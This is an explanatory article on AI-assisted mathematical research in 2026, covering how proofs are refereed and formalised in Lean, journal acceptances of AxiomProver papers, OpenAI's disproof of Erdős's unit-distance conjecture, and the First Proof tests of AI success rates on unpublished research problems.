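# What AI-assisted mathematical research is worth, and whether its papers can be checked at scale

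## What does it take for a mathematical paper to count as checked?

AI-assisted mathematical research is the use of AI, chiefly large language models, to find, write or check mathematical proofs. Computers have been used in proofs since the 1970s, but for decades they only did calculations that people had planned. In July 2025, several language models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. An open problem is a precise question with no published answer. By the end of 2026, language models had settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

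On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had worked with Claude, the company's model. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), an unrefereed history by a forensic psychiatrist, reports that the release consisted of a four-page note and more than seventeen million lines of machine-checkable code, with no paper. Within a day several independently written programs had accepted the proof. No journal had seen it, and Alpöge admitted in the note to not yet having mastered the mathematics around it. Whether such a proof counts as checked depends on what "checked" means, and mathematicians have long used the word to mean several things at once.

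### From problem to literature

In 1983 Yurii Nesterov proposed a faster version of gradient descent, the standard method for finding a function's lowest point by repeatedly stepping downhill. His version picks up speed because the size of each step also depends on earlier steps. For 42 years nobody could prove that it always settles at the lowest point instead of swinging back and forth forever. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ernest Ryu of UCLA began working on the problem with ChatGPT one evening in October 2025. The model kept producing wrong proofs. Ryu checked each one and put the correct steps into the next prompt. He had a proof for a simplified version after about twelve hours of work over three days, and the full result took a few more days.

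After finding an argument, an author writes it up, stating the theorem exactly, giving every step that another expert would need, and crediting the earlier results it uses. Most mathematicians then post a preprint, a paper made public before any journal has refereed it, usually on the server arXiv. A preprint circulates the result and establishes who had it first, but only the author has vouched for it.

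Next comes refereeing, in which an editor asks experts to advise on the submitted paper's correctness, novelty and interest. Greiffenhagen's *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness*, based on 95 interviews with editors and publishers, found that top journals do this in two rounds. Editors first ask senior experts for a quick opinion on whether the result is important. They commission a full review only if that opinion is favourable, and the full review mostly consists of checking that the proof is right.

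Even a full review seldom checks every line. The handbook *A Primer of Mathematical Writing, Second Edition* (2016) tells referees that they should be confident of their opinion on a paper's correctness, even if they have not checked every detail. *Accepted proofs* (2023) describes how a referee who has seen a type of argument before may check only the places where such arguments tend to go wrong. This saves a great deal of time but lets errors through. Greiffenhagen (2024) observes in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* that mathematicians know the published literature contains many mistakes.

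At its best, refereeing works very well. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and questions from Nick Katz, a referee, exposed a gap. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it a year later, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published the result in May 1995. But Fukui is right to call the circumstances exceptional. This was the most important result in decades and had the best possible readers, while an ordinary paper gets much less attention.

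After publication, other mathematicians simplify the proof, explain it and build on it. This is called digestion. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the Fields medallist Terence Tao (2026) adds a final stage, in which the result appears in a textbook with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao thinks this stage is the slowest and the most valuable.

### Correct, new, important, understood

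When people say a result has been checked, they may mean that the argument is correct, that the result is new, that it matters, or that other mathematicians understand it. A result can have some of these properties without the others.

Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map was widely admired, but it was wrong. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved several of the problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that problem 397 had been an exercise in China's 2012 Olympiad team selection, so the proof was correct but the result was not new. Problem 728 was open, but it was minor and could be solved with known methods. By contrast, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, new and clearly important, but a full account for human readers is still in preparation.

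Of these properties, a machine can conclusively check only correctness, and only after someone has turned the proof into code. Otherwise, checking falls to the author, who bears the main responsibility under the American Mathematical Society's guidelines, then to the referees and whoever uses the result later. Authors and referees judge novelty by what they remember and what they can find. AI has made earlier work easier to find. Igor Pak of UCLA told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT turns up references and connections that Google Scholar misses, because Google Scholar does not search by meaning.

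Editors and senior experts judge importance, and Fukui argues that prestige and prior belief influence this judgement more than the others. The importance of a famous problem is rarely in doubt.

Understanding has no formal test. Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture in three preprints in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Mathematicians accepted it after several teams spent years writing long accounts that filled in the argument. Avigad (2026) points out in *Mathematical Understanding* that people ultimately look to mathematics for understanding, not only for true statements, though philosophers of mathematics have traditionally asked what justifies a claim to knowledge.

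### Lean, Mathlib and formalisation

Harrison (2008) defines a formal proof as one written in a precise artificial language that allows only a fixed set of steps, so that a purely mechanical process can verify it. Translating a statement and its proof into such a language is called formalisation, and the programs that verify formal proofs are called proof assistants. Most of the events of 2026 involved Lean, a proof assistant and programming language that Leonardo de Moura began in 2013. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that volunteers maintain.

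Take a fact that every schoolchild knows: for any two natural numbers x and y, x + y equals y + x. In Lean it reads:

```
theorem sum_swaps (x y : Nat) : x + y = y + x := Nat.add_comm x y
```

The word after `theorem` is a name. The brackets declare that x and y are natural numbers. The statement is between the next colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after `:=`. Here the proof applies a fact already in Lean's library. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks whether the proof establishes the statement. If someone changed the statement to x + y = x, the kernel would reject the line. The check is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof.

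The declaration `Nat` specifies a type. Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, uses the same law of addition to explain why proof assistants attach a type to every object. Without types, a user would have to show that both expressions stand for numbers every time the law came up. In a typed language, the way an expression is built settles this, and the language rules out nonsense such as 1 + true.

The kernel certifies only that the formal statement follows from the given axioms in the given library. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that acceptance does not by itself establish that the code matches the intended theorem, or that the result is new or significant. The match between a formal statement and the written theorem is called statement fidelity. The line above is about natural numbers, so if someone presented it as a theorem about all real numbers, the proof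 would be valid but would prove a different statement. In advanced mathematics, such a mismatch can be far harder to spot.

### Two precedents

Doubts about proofs that nobody can read go back to 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one fragment from a list of more than 1,400. For every fragment on the list, they also showed that one can shrink the map, colour the smaller map with four colours and turn that colouring into a four-colouring of the original. This contradicts the assumption that the original needs five colours, so no such map exists. A computer needed over a thousand hours to go through the fragments.

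Readers could check the text of the proof, but checking the code was impractical. Gonthier explains that rerunning the program was weak evidence, because a programmer's mistake gives the same wrong answer every time. In 2000 he set out to prove formally that part of the code from a simpler version of the proof was correct. He succeeded, but this left open whether the description of what the code should do was itself correct. Settling that required formalising the entire theorem, which he completed in 2005 in the proof assistant Coq. A sceptic now has to trust a small general-purpose kernel and the statement of the theorem, but not the special-purpose programs.

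The *Annals of Mathematics* published a proof of the Kepler conjecture that its referees could not fully check. The conjecture, from 1611, says that no packing of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, about 74 percent. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998 with some 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. After years of work, a panel of referees reported that they were "99% certain" but could not certify all the calculations. The journal published the main paper in 2005. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) says the proof appeared "without complete certification from the referees".

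Hales had by then started Flyspeck, a project to formalise the whole proof, which a large international team finished in 2014. Checking one of its computational parts took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The team corrected hundreds of small errors, the most serious of which was in the original's most technical estimate. They also redesigned the proof to suit the machine, so they do not claim to have shown that the 1998 text is free of error. The referees' verdict looks right in hindsight, because the theorem was true and the paper did contain mistakes that they had not been able to rule out.

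Flyspeck is also a good place to see statement fidelity at work. Density in infinite space is a limit, which is awkward to formalise, so Hales and colleagues proved a statement about finite containers. For every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a sphere of radius r contains at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

centres of balls. Each ball takes up 1/r³ of the sphere's volume. Dividing by r³ therefore turns the bound into a density of at most π/√18 + c/r, and as r grows the last term vanishes. The step back to Kepler's wording is easy, but it lies outside the formal statement and a person has to take it.

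### How much of the work the AI did

In both precedents, people came up with the ideas and used a computer for the labour. With language models, the division of work varies from paper to paper. A proof is AI-generated if its mathematical argument came from an AI system, regardless of who wrote the paper. It is AI-assisted if both people and an AI system contributed mathematical ideas. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) makes finer distinctions by splitting research into four stages and grading each one separately.

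| Stage | Grades |
|---|---|
| Formulation | F-0: people pose the problem. F-1: AI materially reshapes it. F-2: AI originates it. |
| Solution | S-0: a direct prompt, perhaps with brief follow-ups. S-1: a sustained exchange between people and AI. S-2: an automated search or a team of AI agents. |
| Verification of the reasoning | A-0: nobody has checked all of it. A-1: the authors have. A-2: an independent expert has. A-3: a proof assistant has. |
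| Verification of the computations | N-0: the proof needs none. N-1: ordinary numerical evidence. N-2: a rigorous certificate. N-3: a certificate that others have replayed or that forms part of a formal proof. |
| Articulation | T-0: AI writes the final text. T-1: the authors revise an AI draft. T-2: people build the exposition. |

The solution grades describe how the work was done, not how the credit is shared, since a single prompt can return one useful reference or an entire proof. In the lightest use, a mathematician uses a model to search the literature, or as what Johannes Schmitt of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich calls a conversation partner, one that is often wrong but still worth talking to. Ravi Vakil of Stanford and his colleagues used a Google model more heavily. It proved a simple case, and its proof suggested how the general argument should go. They then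 sketched that argument and had the model fill in the details. Ryu's work on Nesterov's method was a sustained exchange with a model, in which Ryu did the verifying.

In the most automated cases, people supply only the statement to be proved. Liu reports that Rethlas, a system from Liu's circle of collaborators, took 44 minutes to prove a result about algebraic groups for which GPT-5.5 Pro, working alone, had given a wrong proof. In Rethlas, one AI agent writes a proof and a second checks it without seeing the first agent's reasoning. They repeat this until the second agent finds no errors or gaps.

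The verification grades matter most for whether a paper counts as checked. Tian and Narayanan hold that a result is only as secure as the weakest part it depends on. One of their cases is a set of bounds on the capacity of the binary deletion channel, a model of a communication line that loses bits at random. AI agents developed the argument and drafted the manuscript under the direction of Dimitris Papailiopoulos. Rigorous certificates back the numerical part. But Papailiopoulos has said publicly that he did not fully understand the proof, so Tian and Narayanan infer that nobody had checked the reasoning that connects the numbers to the channel, and they treat the theorem as provisional. Vincent Tan, by contrast, states in two papers on a different channel that he verified every statement and proof himself, which earns A-1.

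The grade is often unknown. A paper's disclosure statement is meant to say which AI tools the authors used and for what, but it may give little more than the model's name. GPT-5.5 Pro found the counterexample that disproved a ten-year-old conjecture about entropy, but the public account doesn't make clear whether that took one prompt or a long conversation.

### The main events of 2026

The dates below come mostly from Liu, with the Leiden Declaration from Tao and the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from Fukui.

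| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2 Pro proves several Erdős problems |
| February | Eleven mathematicians set AI systems the first First Proof test; Google DeepMind presents its research agent Aletheia |
| May | An OpenAI model disproves Erdős's unit distance conjecture |
| June | Mathematicians publish the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics |
| July | Alpöge and Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture in three and more dimensions |
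| August | OpenAI releases results on ten open problems; Alpöge and colleagues, with Claude, construct a Hadamard matrix of order 668; Alpöge posts a complex structure on the six-sphere |
| September | Claude completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem; OpenAI releases a proof of blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes equations |
| October | OpenAI releases 722 AI-written manuscripts |
| November | Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis; Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge post a proof of blow-up for the unforced Navier–Stokes equations |

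## Which AI-generated proofs have journals accepted?

*AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 12 February 2026) reported that no major mathematics journal had published a refereed proof citing the use of a language model. Most of AI's successes until then had been solutions to minor Erdős problems, which are rarely worth submitting to a journal. Several mathematicians predicted the first acceptances before the end of the year.

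In late May, the Axios article *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* reported that five journals had accepted papers from Axiom Math, a Californian startup that investors value at $1.6 billion. Each paper pairs an article written by people with a Lean proof by the company's AI system, AxiomProver. A mathematician describes a problem in ordinary mathematical language to AxiomProver, which then writes one file that states the problem in Lean and another that proves it. A separate checker confirms that the second file proves what the first states.

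Axiom called the five journals "leading", but neither Axios nor *Selected publications*, a list on Axiom Math's website, names them. One is the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A*, a respected specialist journal, which published *Fel's conjecture on syzygies of numerical semigroups* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026). Axiom's web pages on two number theory papers, *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) and *ABC implies that Ramanujan's tau function misses almost all primes* (2026), have a link labelled "Journal". Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) thank a referee in a revision of *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one* dated 7 July. The fifth paper may be one of two preprints from April that follow the same format, *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* (2026) and *A quadratic form generalization of rational dinv* (2026).

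| Paper | Preprint | Sign of refereeing | What AxiomProver received | What the Lean proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues on Fel's conjecture | February | Volume 224 of the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A* | The conjecture and its definitions | The whole conjecture |
| Chen and colleagues on k-differentials | February | Thanks to a referee | The bare conjecture, then a lemma to formalise | The lemma |
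| *Almost all primes are partially regular* | February | "Journal" link | The central theorem and its definitions | That theorem, but not its consequences |
| *ABC implies that Ramanujan's tau function misses almost all primes* | March | "Journal" link | The main theorem, key lemmas, earlier papers and two results to assume | The main theorem and two lemmas, given those two results |

### Fel's conjecture

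Suppose a country has only coins worth 3 and 5. People can pay every whole amount exactly except 1, 2, 4 and 7. Mathematicians call the set of payable amounts a numerical semigroup and the missing amounts its gaps. They also describe the relations between the coins with a polynomial, here 1 − z¹⁵. The exponent is 15 because that is the smallest amount people can pay both with 3s alone and with 5s alone.

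Fel used such polynomials to define a sequence of numbers K₀, K₁, K₂, …, and conjectured a formula that gives all of them from the gaps and the coin values alone. For K₀, the formula adds the number of gaps to half of (the sum of the coins minus 1). With coins 3 and 5, that makes 4 + 7/2 = 15/2, the same value that the polynomial gives. The formula is more complicated for the later numbers, and the hard part was proving it for every set of coins.

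Axiom Math's *Proof of Concept* (2026) reports that AxiomProver received the conjecture and its definitions, a one-line instruction to state and prove it in Lean, and a file specifying the Lean version. After that, nobody gave hints, supplied lemmas or repaired the code. The proof replaces z with eᵗ, which turns the polynomial into a power series, and then compares coefficients on both sides. This takes many intermediate identities and a lot of bookkeeping.

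People chose the problem and wrote the article. The preprint, *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026), lists 21 people by role, while the journal version has five authors.

Axiom says it wanted a problem that was unsolved but close enough to existing theory that a neat formula ought to exist, and one that Mathlib could already handle. Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, had also written a paper with Fel about the polynomials that appear in the formula. In a thread on the Lean community's chat forum called *AxiomProver solves an open problem* (Nguyễn, 2026), Thomas Browning called the announcement "slightly overhyped". Acceptance by a good combinatorics journal is compatible with that view. It means that an editor and referees thought the result worth publishing in its field, and most published theorems interest mainly specialists.

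Ono told Axios that in some cases AxiomProver had gone from an open problem to a complete, machine-checked proof in "roughly 24 hours". Axios doesn't report which cases. That time covers the machine's search, but not choosing the problem, writing the article or refereeing it. Ono holds shares in the company, according to a correction to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026).

### The parity paper, step by step

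Axiom learned of the conjecture in the parity paper at the Joint Mathematics Meetings in January 2026, when Dawei Chen told Ono about a gap in his earlier work with Quentin Gendron. Chen and Gendron had studied k-differentials, objects that give a surface a flat geometry except at a few points. The space of all k-differentials of a given kind can fall into separate pieces, and a quantity called spin parity, which is either even or odd, helps tell the pieces apart. They had a rule for spin parity on spheres and doughnut-shaped surfaces, but its proof depended on an unproved statement about whole numbers.

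The conjecture concerns an odd number k, at least 3, and a number n such that neither n nor n + 1 shares a factor with k. Let m = (k − 1)/2, and for each b from 1 to m, let r be the remainder when bn is divided by k. Let N be the number of values of b for which r is at most m and b + r is more than m. The conjecture is that N is odd exactly when (k + 1)/4, rounded down, is odd.

If k = 11, then m = 5 and (k + 1)/4 = 3. When n = 1, every remainder r equals b, and the condition holds for b = 3, 4 and 5, so N = 3. When n = 2, it holds only for b = 2, so N = 1. N is odd in both cases.

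Axiom gave AxiomProver this statement with no geometry, no references and no hint about methods. AxiomProver found a step that the specialists had missed, which was to write N as a difference of two sums:

N = F(n + 1) − F(n), where F(a) = ⌊(a + m)/k⌋ + ⌊(2a + m)/k⌋ + … + ⌊(ma + m)/k⌋

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. For k = 11 and n = 2, F(3) = 4 and F(2) = 3, which gives N = 1 again.

One of n and n + 1 is odd and the other is even, so it is enough to show that F(a) is even when a is odd, and that when a is even, F(a) is odd exactly when ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋ is. The proof uses the Jacobi symbol, a quantity equal to 1 or −1 that is determined by a and k. Two nineteenth-century results each compute the symbol from whether a certain count is even or odd, and F(a) is the sum of the two counts. When a is odd, the counts are both even or both odd, so their sum is even. When a is even, the first result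 needs a correction of 1 + 2 + … + m, which equals (k² − 1)/8 and is odd exactly when ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋ is.

A referee could check this argument by hand in an afternoon. The Lean proof covers only the identity N = F(n + 1) − F(n). Chen and colleagues emphasise that they did not formalise the geometry, but they also call the identity equivalent to the conjecture's number-theoretic content. That claim is too strong, because the Lean theorem they print assumes that k is odd but does not address whether N is odd or even. The Jacobi symbol argument depends on the written proof, so a referee still had to read that proof.

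The July version makes it unusually easy for readers to compare the Lean code with the written identity. It prints the Lean statement beside an explanation of two points that a newcomer would miss. Dividing natural numbers in Lean rounds down, so the code contains no rounding symbol. Subtracting them never gives a result below zero, so the theorem converts both sums to integers before subtracting.

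### Two proofs of the same theorem

The two number theory papers raise a different question about what the referees saw. *Almost all primes are partially regular* builds on the work of Ernst Kummer, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem for a class of exponents called regular primes. A prime p is regular if it divides none of the numerators of certain Bernoulli numbers, a classical sequence of fractions. The new theorem is that almost every prime passes at least the first part of this test, up to roughly the √p-th Bernoulli number.

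"Almost every" here means that the share of primes below X that fail the test shrinks towards zero as X grows. For any α greater than 1/2, the test runs up to √p/(log p)^α, and at most a constant times X/(log X)^(2α) of the roughly X/log X primes below X fail it. According to Axiom Math's *Primes*, AxiomProver proved this theorem from its statement. Together with known theorems by Herbrand, Ribet and Leopoldt, the result establishes, for almost all primes, part of Vandiver's conjecture, an open problem about the number systems Kummer studied.

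The other paper concerns Ramanujan's tau function, the sequence 1, −24, 252, … that comes from multiplying out q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴… Ignoring sign, its values are occasionally prime. D. H. Lehmer found a 26-digit example at n = 251². The theorem limits the number of primes below X that occur this way to at most about X^(13/22), a vanishing share of them. The proof assumes the abc conjecture, an open problem about how the prime factors of a, b and a + b are related. Axiom Math's *Infinitely Rare* says that AxiomProver was allowed to assume that conjecture and an earlier result by Xiong, and that the human authors wrote the article without AI.

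In both papers, the authors warn that AxiomProver's proofs do not resemble the argument in the article, at least at first glance. Lean code is written for a type-checker, and turning it into an explanation for people takes far more than reformatting. A referee who reads the article is therefore judging a different proof from the one Lean checked. This helps confidence in the theorem, since an error in the article's argument would not affect the Lean proof, but it makes acceptance weak evidence about the quality of the AI's own argument. In the tau paper, AxiomProver also received the key lemmas, so people had already supplied much of the proof strategy. Fel's conjecture and the parity paper are better examples of journals considering mathematics devised by an AI system.

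### The unit-distance conjecture

The most celebrated AI-generated proof of the spring became public without journal publication. It concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a plane. Nine points spaced one unit apart in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. In 1946 Erdős showed that a grid with carefully chosen spacing gives slightly more pairs than a simple grid, and he conjectured that no arrangement could give many more than that. He later offered $500 for a disproof.

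In May 2026, a team at OpenAI gave the question to an internal general-purpose reasoning model. The model produced hundreds of pages of reasoning and found a better arrangement, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. Will Sawin of Princeton, who soon improved on the arrangement, puts the gain at roughly one percent more pairs each time the number of points doubles. Even this small gain compounds without limit, and Erdős's conjecture rules out any fixed percentage gain per doubling.

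The construction uses algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the ordinary integers. The model generalised Erdős's grid by keeping the scale fixed and moving to a richer number system at every step. Each system gives a highly symmetrical lattice in a space of many dimensions, and the points in the plane are a kind of projection of that lattice. Sawin points out that a more obvious generalisation, taking bigger and bigger pieces of a single number system, only leads back to Erdős's bound.

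OpenAI privately asked several mathematicians to check the proof. The Decoder reports in *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* that nine of them wrote a companion paper that verified, shortened and generalized it. Most submitted papers get less attention than this. But OpenAI chose these readers, whereas in ordinary refereeing an editor does. The outside experts also saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning.

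The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, wrote that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* and the journal had wanted a quick assessment, "I would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation." OpenAI had solicited his opinion, and it covers only what top journals decide first, which is whether a result is important enough for a full review. Neither Scientific American nor The Decoder reports that anyone had submitted the proof to any journal.

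The other experts agreed that the result was important, but some were less impressed by the method. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks Erdős's problems, had put the conjecture on a list of his ten favourites a month earlier. Bloom notes that the disproof contains no fundamentally new geometric tools, which proving Erdős right would probably have required. The model met all the conditions for finding the disproof, which few people did: spending serious time on the problem, betting against Erdős, thinking of moving his construction to other number systems, and knowing a specialised branch of number theory well.

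Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks the experts who gathered to study the answer would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one. Gowers at first believed that the AI had proved the conjecture, and spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be "all over for mathematicians". Learning that it was a disproof was "a big relief", because the AI could have found one through patience and trial and error.

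Wood also found very similar ideas in the literature that the model had not credited. A good referee would normally have asked for those citations before publication. *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* (Hulick, 2026) reported that by June the argument had shifted from whether the result was correct to how mathematicians should check such proofs, credit ideas and keep research open to everyone.

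### Work that does not go to a journal

Some AI-generated results might have passed refereeing as separate papers but appeared in another form. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and AI agents to prove five results about Banach spaces, which are spaces, often infinite-dimensional, with a notion of length. The specialists Tomasz Kania and Kevin Beanland proposed four of the problems, and one of the authors proposed the fifth.

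The first problem is about points at distance 1 from the origin. A classical theorem says that every infinite-dimensional normed space contains an infinite sequence of such points in which any two are more than 1 apart, by some fixed margin. In a space over the complex numbers, one can rotate a point by multiplying it by a complex number of size 1. Kania asked whether every infinite-dimensional complex space has a sequence that keeps a fixed margin even if someone rotates one point of a pair to bring it as close as possible to the other. Mathematicians had proved this only for certain kinds of space, and the model's proof covers every infinite-dimensional complex normed space.

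This project did not use Lean. The authors read the proofs, checked the references, fixed minor mistakes and took responsibility for the result. They believe that several of the five could have been separate papers, but they released all five in July as a single preprint. A count of journal acceptances would not include this work, though its problems came from specialists who wanted the answers.

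Axiom has also kept producing papers. Its list for September to December includes work that people and AI developed together over several weeks, and results that the company formalised with AxiomProver. One result, from October, is a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis for a large family of related functions.

### How much weight an acceptance can bear

Axiom's five acceptances are not enough to calculate an acceptance rate. Axios reported that the company had more papers under review, but not how many it had submitted or how many journals had rejected them. Journals normally keep rejections confidential, so the public record overrepresents successes. *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials* (2026) reports failures as well as successes. Its authors gave AxiomProver ten conjectures, and it formalised and proved six.

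Companies also decide what to submit. Another Axiom preprint, *Dead ends in square-free digit walks* (2026), is about square-free numbers, which are not divisible by 4, 9 or any other square above 1. It studies how often someone lengthening such a number digit by digit gets stuck because no next digit would keep it square-free. AxiomProver worked out the formula without being told the answer and proved it in Lean. But wal.sh's *AxiomProver* (2026), a page on a personal website, reports that the authors later added a note to the preprint saying that Mirsky had proved the result in 1947 and that they would not submit it. Lean could not detect that the result was already known, but a referee who knew Mirsky's paper might have.

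Howlett's observation in February was about major journals. The *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A* has high standards within combinatorics, but mathematicians usually send their biggest results to general journals such as the *Annals*. The paper on Fel's conjecture shows that AI-generated mathematics can meet the ordinary standard of a good specialist journal. Gowers's opinion suggests that the unit-distance proof could meet a much higher standard, but an opinion is weaker evidence than an acceptance.

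Journal acceptance adds little assurance that a theorem is correct when a Lean proof covers the whole theorem and the Lean statement matches it. Publication alone is a weaker guarantee. In October 2026, Axiom's engineers were formalising a published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem when they found counterexamples to a claim the proof relied on. The theorem is part of the classification of the basic building blocks of finite groups. Other proofs of it remain valid, so the classification is safe.

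Mathematicians have already begun to use machine-checked results without waiting for a journal. The day after Axiom finished its partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, the Fields medallist Manjul Bhargava used it to make a major advance on Artin's conjecture. He showed that for every whole number a except −1 and the perfect squares, a positive proportion of primes p have the property that the powers of a leave every nonzero remainder when divided by p.

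## How often does AI succeed on problems fixed in advance?

A success rate is the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted. Companies that announce AI-generated proofs usually give only the number solved. In August 2026, OpenAI released results on ten open problems, each with a Lean certificate, as Liu notes. The certificates show that the proofs are correct, but not how many problems OpenAI attempted, which could be twelve or two thousand.

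Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". Following a lecture by Tao, they list several problems with them. Companies often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they used or how far mathematicians steered the model. Part of a solution may already have been in the literature, and so in the model's training data. Nobody can compare different companies' models, because the companies try different problems.

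Tao gives a template for claims about AI in research: some AI tools can do some research tasks in some fields, at some expense, with some supervision and some success rate. Most of the public debate is about which versions of this claim are true. Measuring the success rate requires choosing the problems before any system tries them and then reporting every outcome. Several groups did this in 2026 and found rates from zero to nine in ten, depending on the system and even more on the problems.

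### First Proof's trial run

First Proof is a project in which academic mathematicians test AI on questions whose answers they have found but not yet published. In February 2026, in *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own research, for each of which they had a proof of at most five pages. They encrypted the answers and gave everyone a week to answer the questions.

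The organisers had tried public models. According to The Sociable, models including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think produced confidently worded proofs for all ten questions, and two were correct. Companies entered stronger systems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten. Harvard University reported that the entrants had collectively solved at least six.

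That figure combines everyone's successes, so it isn't the success rate of any one system. No one formally graded the proofs, and some were nearly impossible to check. It was also hard to tell how much the AI had relied on guidance from mathematicians. The organisers concluded that next time they would have to run the systems themselves.

### Ten problems, four systems, thirty referees

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the stricter test that followed in June. Mathematicians in ten areas contributed problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. They agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system beforehand, except in a setting where the provider kept no data. An expert checked each human proof. The organisers then gave the problems to several ordinary models for up to 30 minutes each, and none solved any of the ten that made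 the final list. Two other candidate problems were dropped because their answers followed quickly from published results.

The organisers tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times to plan, write and check a proof. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt, with no human help. Thirty experts graded the solutions at a meeting at Harvard. Two or three of them read each solution, which was labelled with a random animal name instead of the system's name. Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

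Referees chose from four verdicts. They called a solution essentially flawless if it had only stylistic problems, and said it needed minor revisions if any expert could fix its errors without a second review. Both verdicts counted as passes. A solution needed major revisions if it had a serious flaw in a potentially workable strategy, and was rejected if it had no clearly salvageable strategy.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passes | Cost |
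|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 of 10 | $1,014 (estimate) |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil submitted nothing on Problem 6 because errors on OpenAI's servers continued past its time limit. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, ProofCouncil's main model, solved that problem alone. This is presumably why Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as "six or seven". Momus also had technical faults, so its score may understate its ability.

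With only ten problems, a single result changes a system's success rate by ten percentage points, so the gap between ProofCouncil and ChatGPT is too small to rank them with confidence. The problems were also not a random sample of research mathematics. The early screening removed some easy ones, but every problem on the list had a short proof that somebody had already found, whereas an open problem may not have a short proof.

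### What the systems could and could not do

The best answer was ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 5, which concerns an equation for heat spreading along a rod under random noise, with an extra push wherever the temperature is exactly zero. The question was whether such a system can have more than one long-run statistical pattern. It can't, and three specialists had taken four to five weeks to prove this. ProofCouncil used a different method and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated its proof essentially flawless.

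Problem 3 had no complete human solution. Several coins, whose weights add up to 1, are flipped, and each lands heads with probability p. The task is to find every p for which the heads weigh at least p in total with probability at least p, whatever the number of coins and their weights. This fails for p = 0.4 because, with three equal weights, the heads weigh at least 0.4 only if two or more coins land heads, which has probability 0.352. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set the problem, had proved that the inequality holds for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by linking it to a conjecture almost 40 years old.

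ProofCouncil missed that link, but it found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proved the inequality for p = 1/k, and for p = 2/k with k ≥ 6. The 2/k result appeared to be new, and the referees passed the solution. The UCLA harness and ChatGPT produced arguments for the whole remaining range up to 1/3. Each argument depended on a lemma that does not appear in the papers it cited, and the referees constructed a counterexample to the UCLA version.

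The time people had spent on a problem poorly predicted how well the AI systems would do on it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy put four to five months into the work behind Problem 6, which two systems solved almost flawlessly. Larry Guth spent about two weeks, part-time, on Problem 4, and no system made substantial progress on it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the mathematicians, because Greene and McCoy also had to discover what they could prove, while the AI systems received the finished statement.

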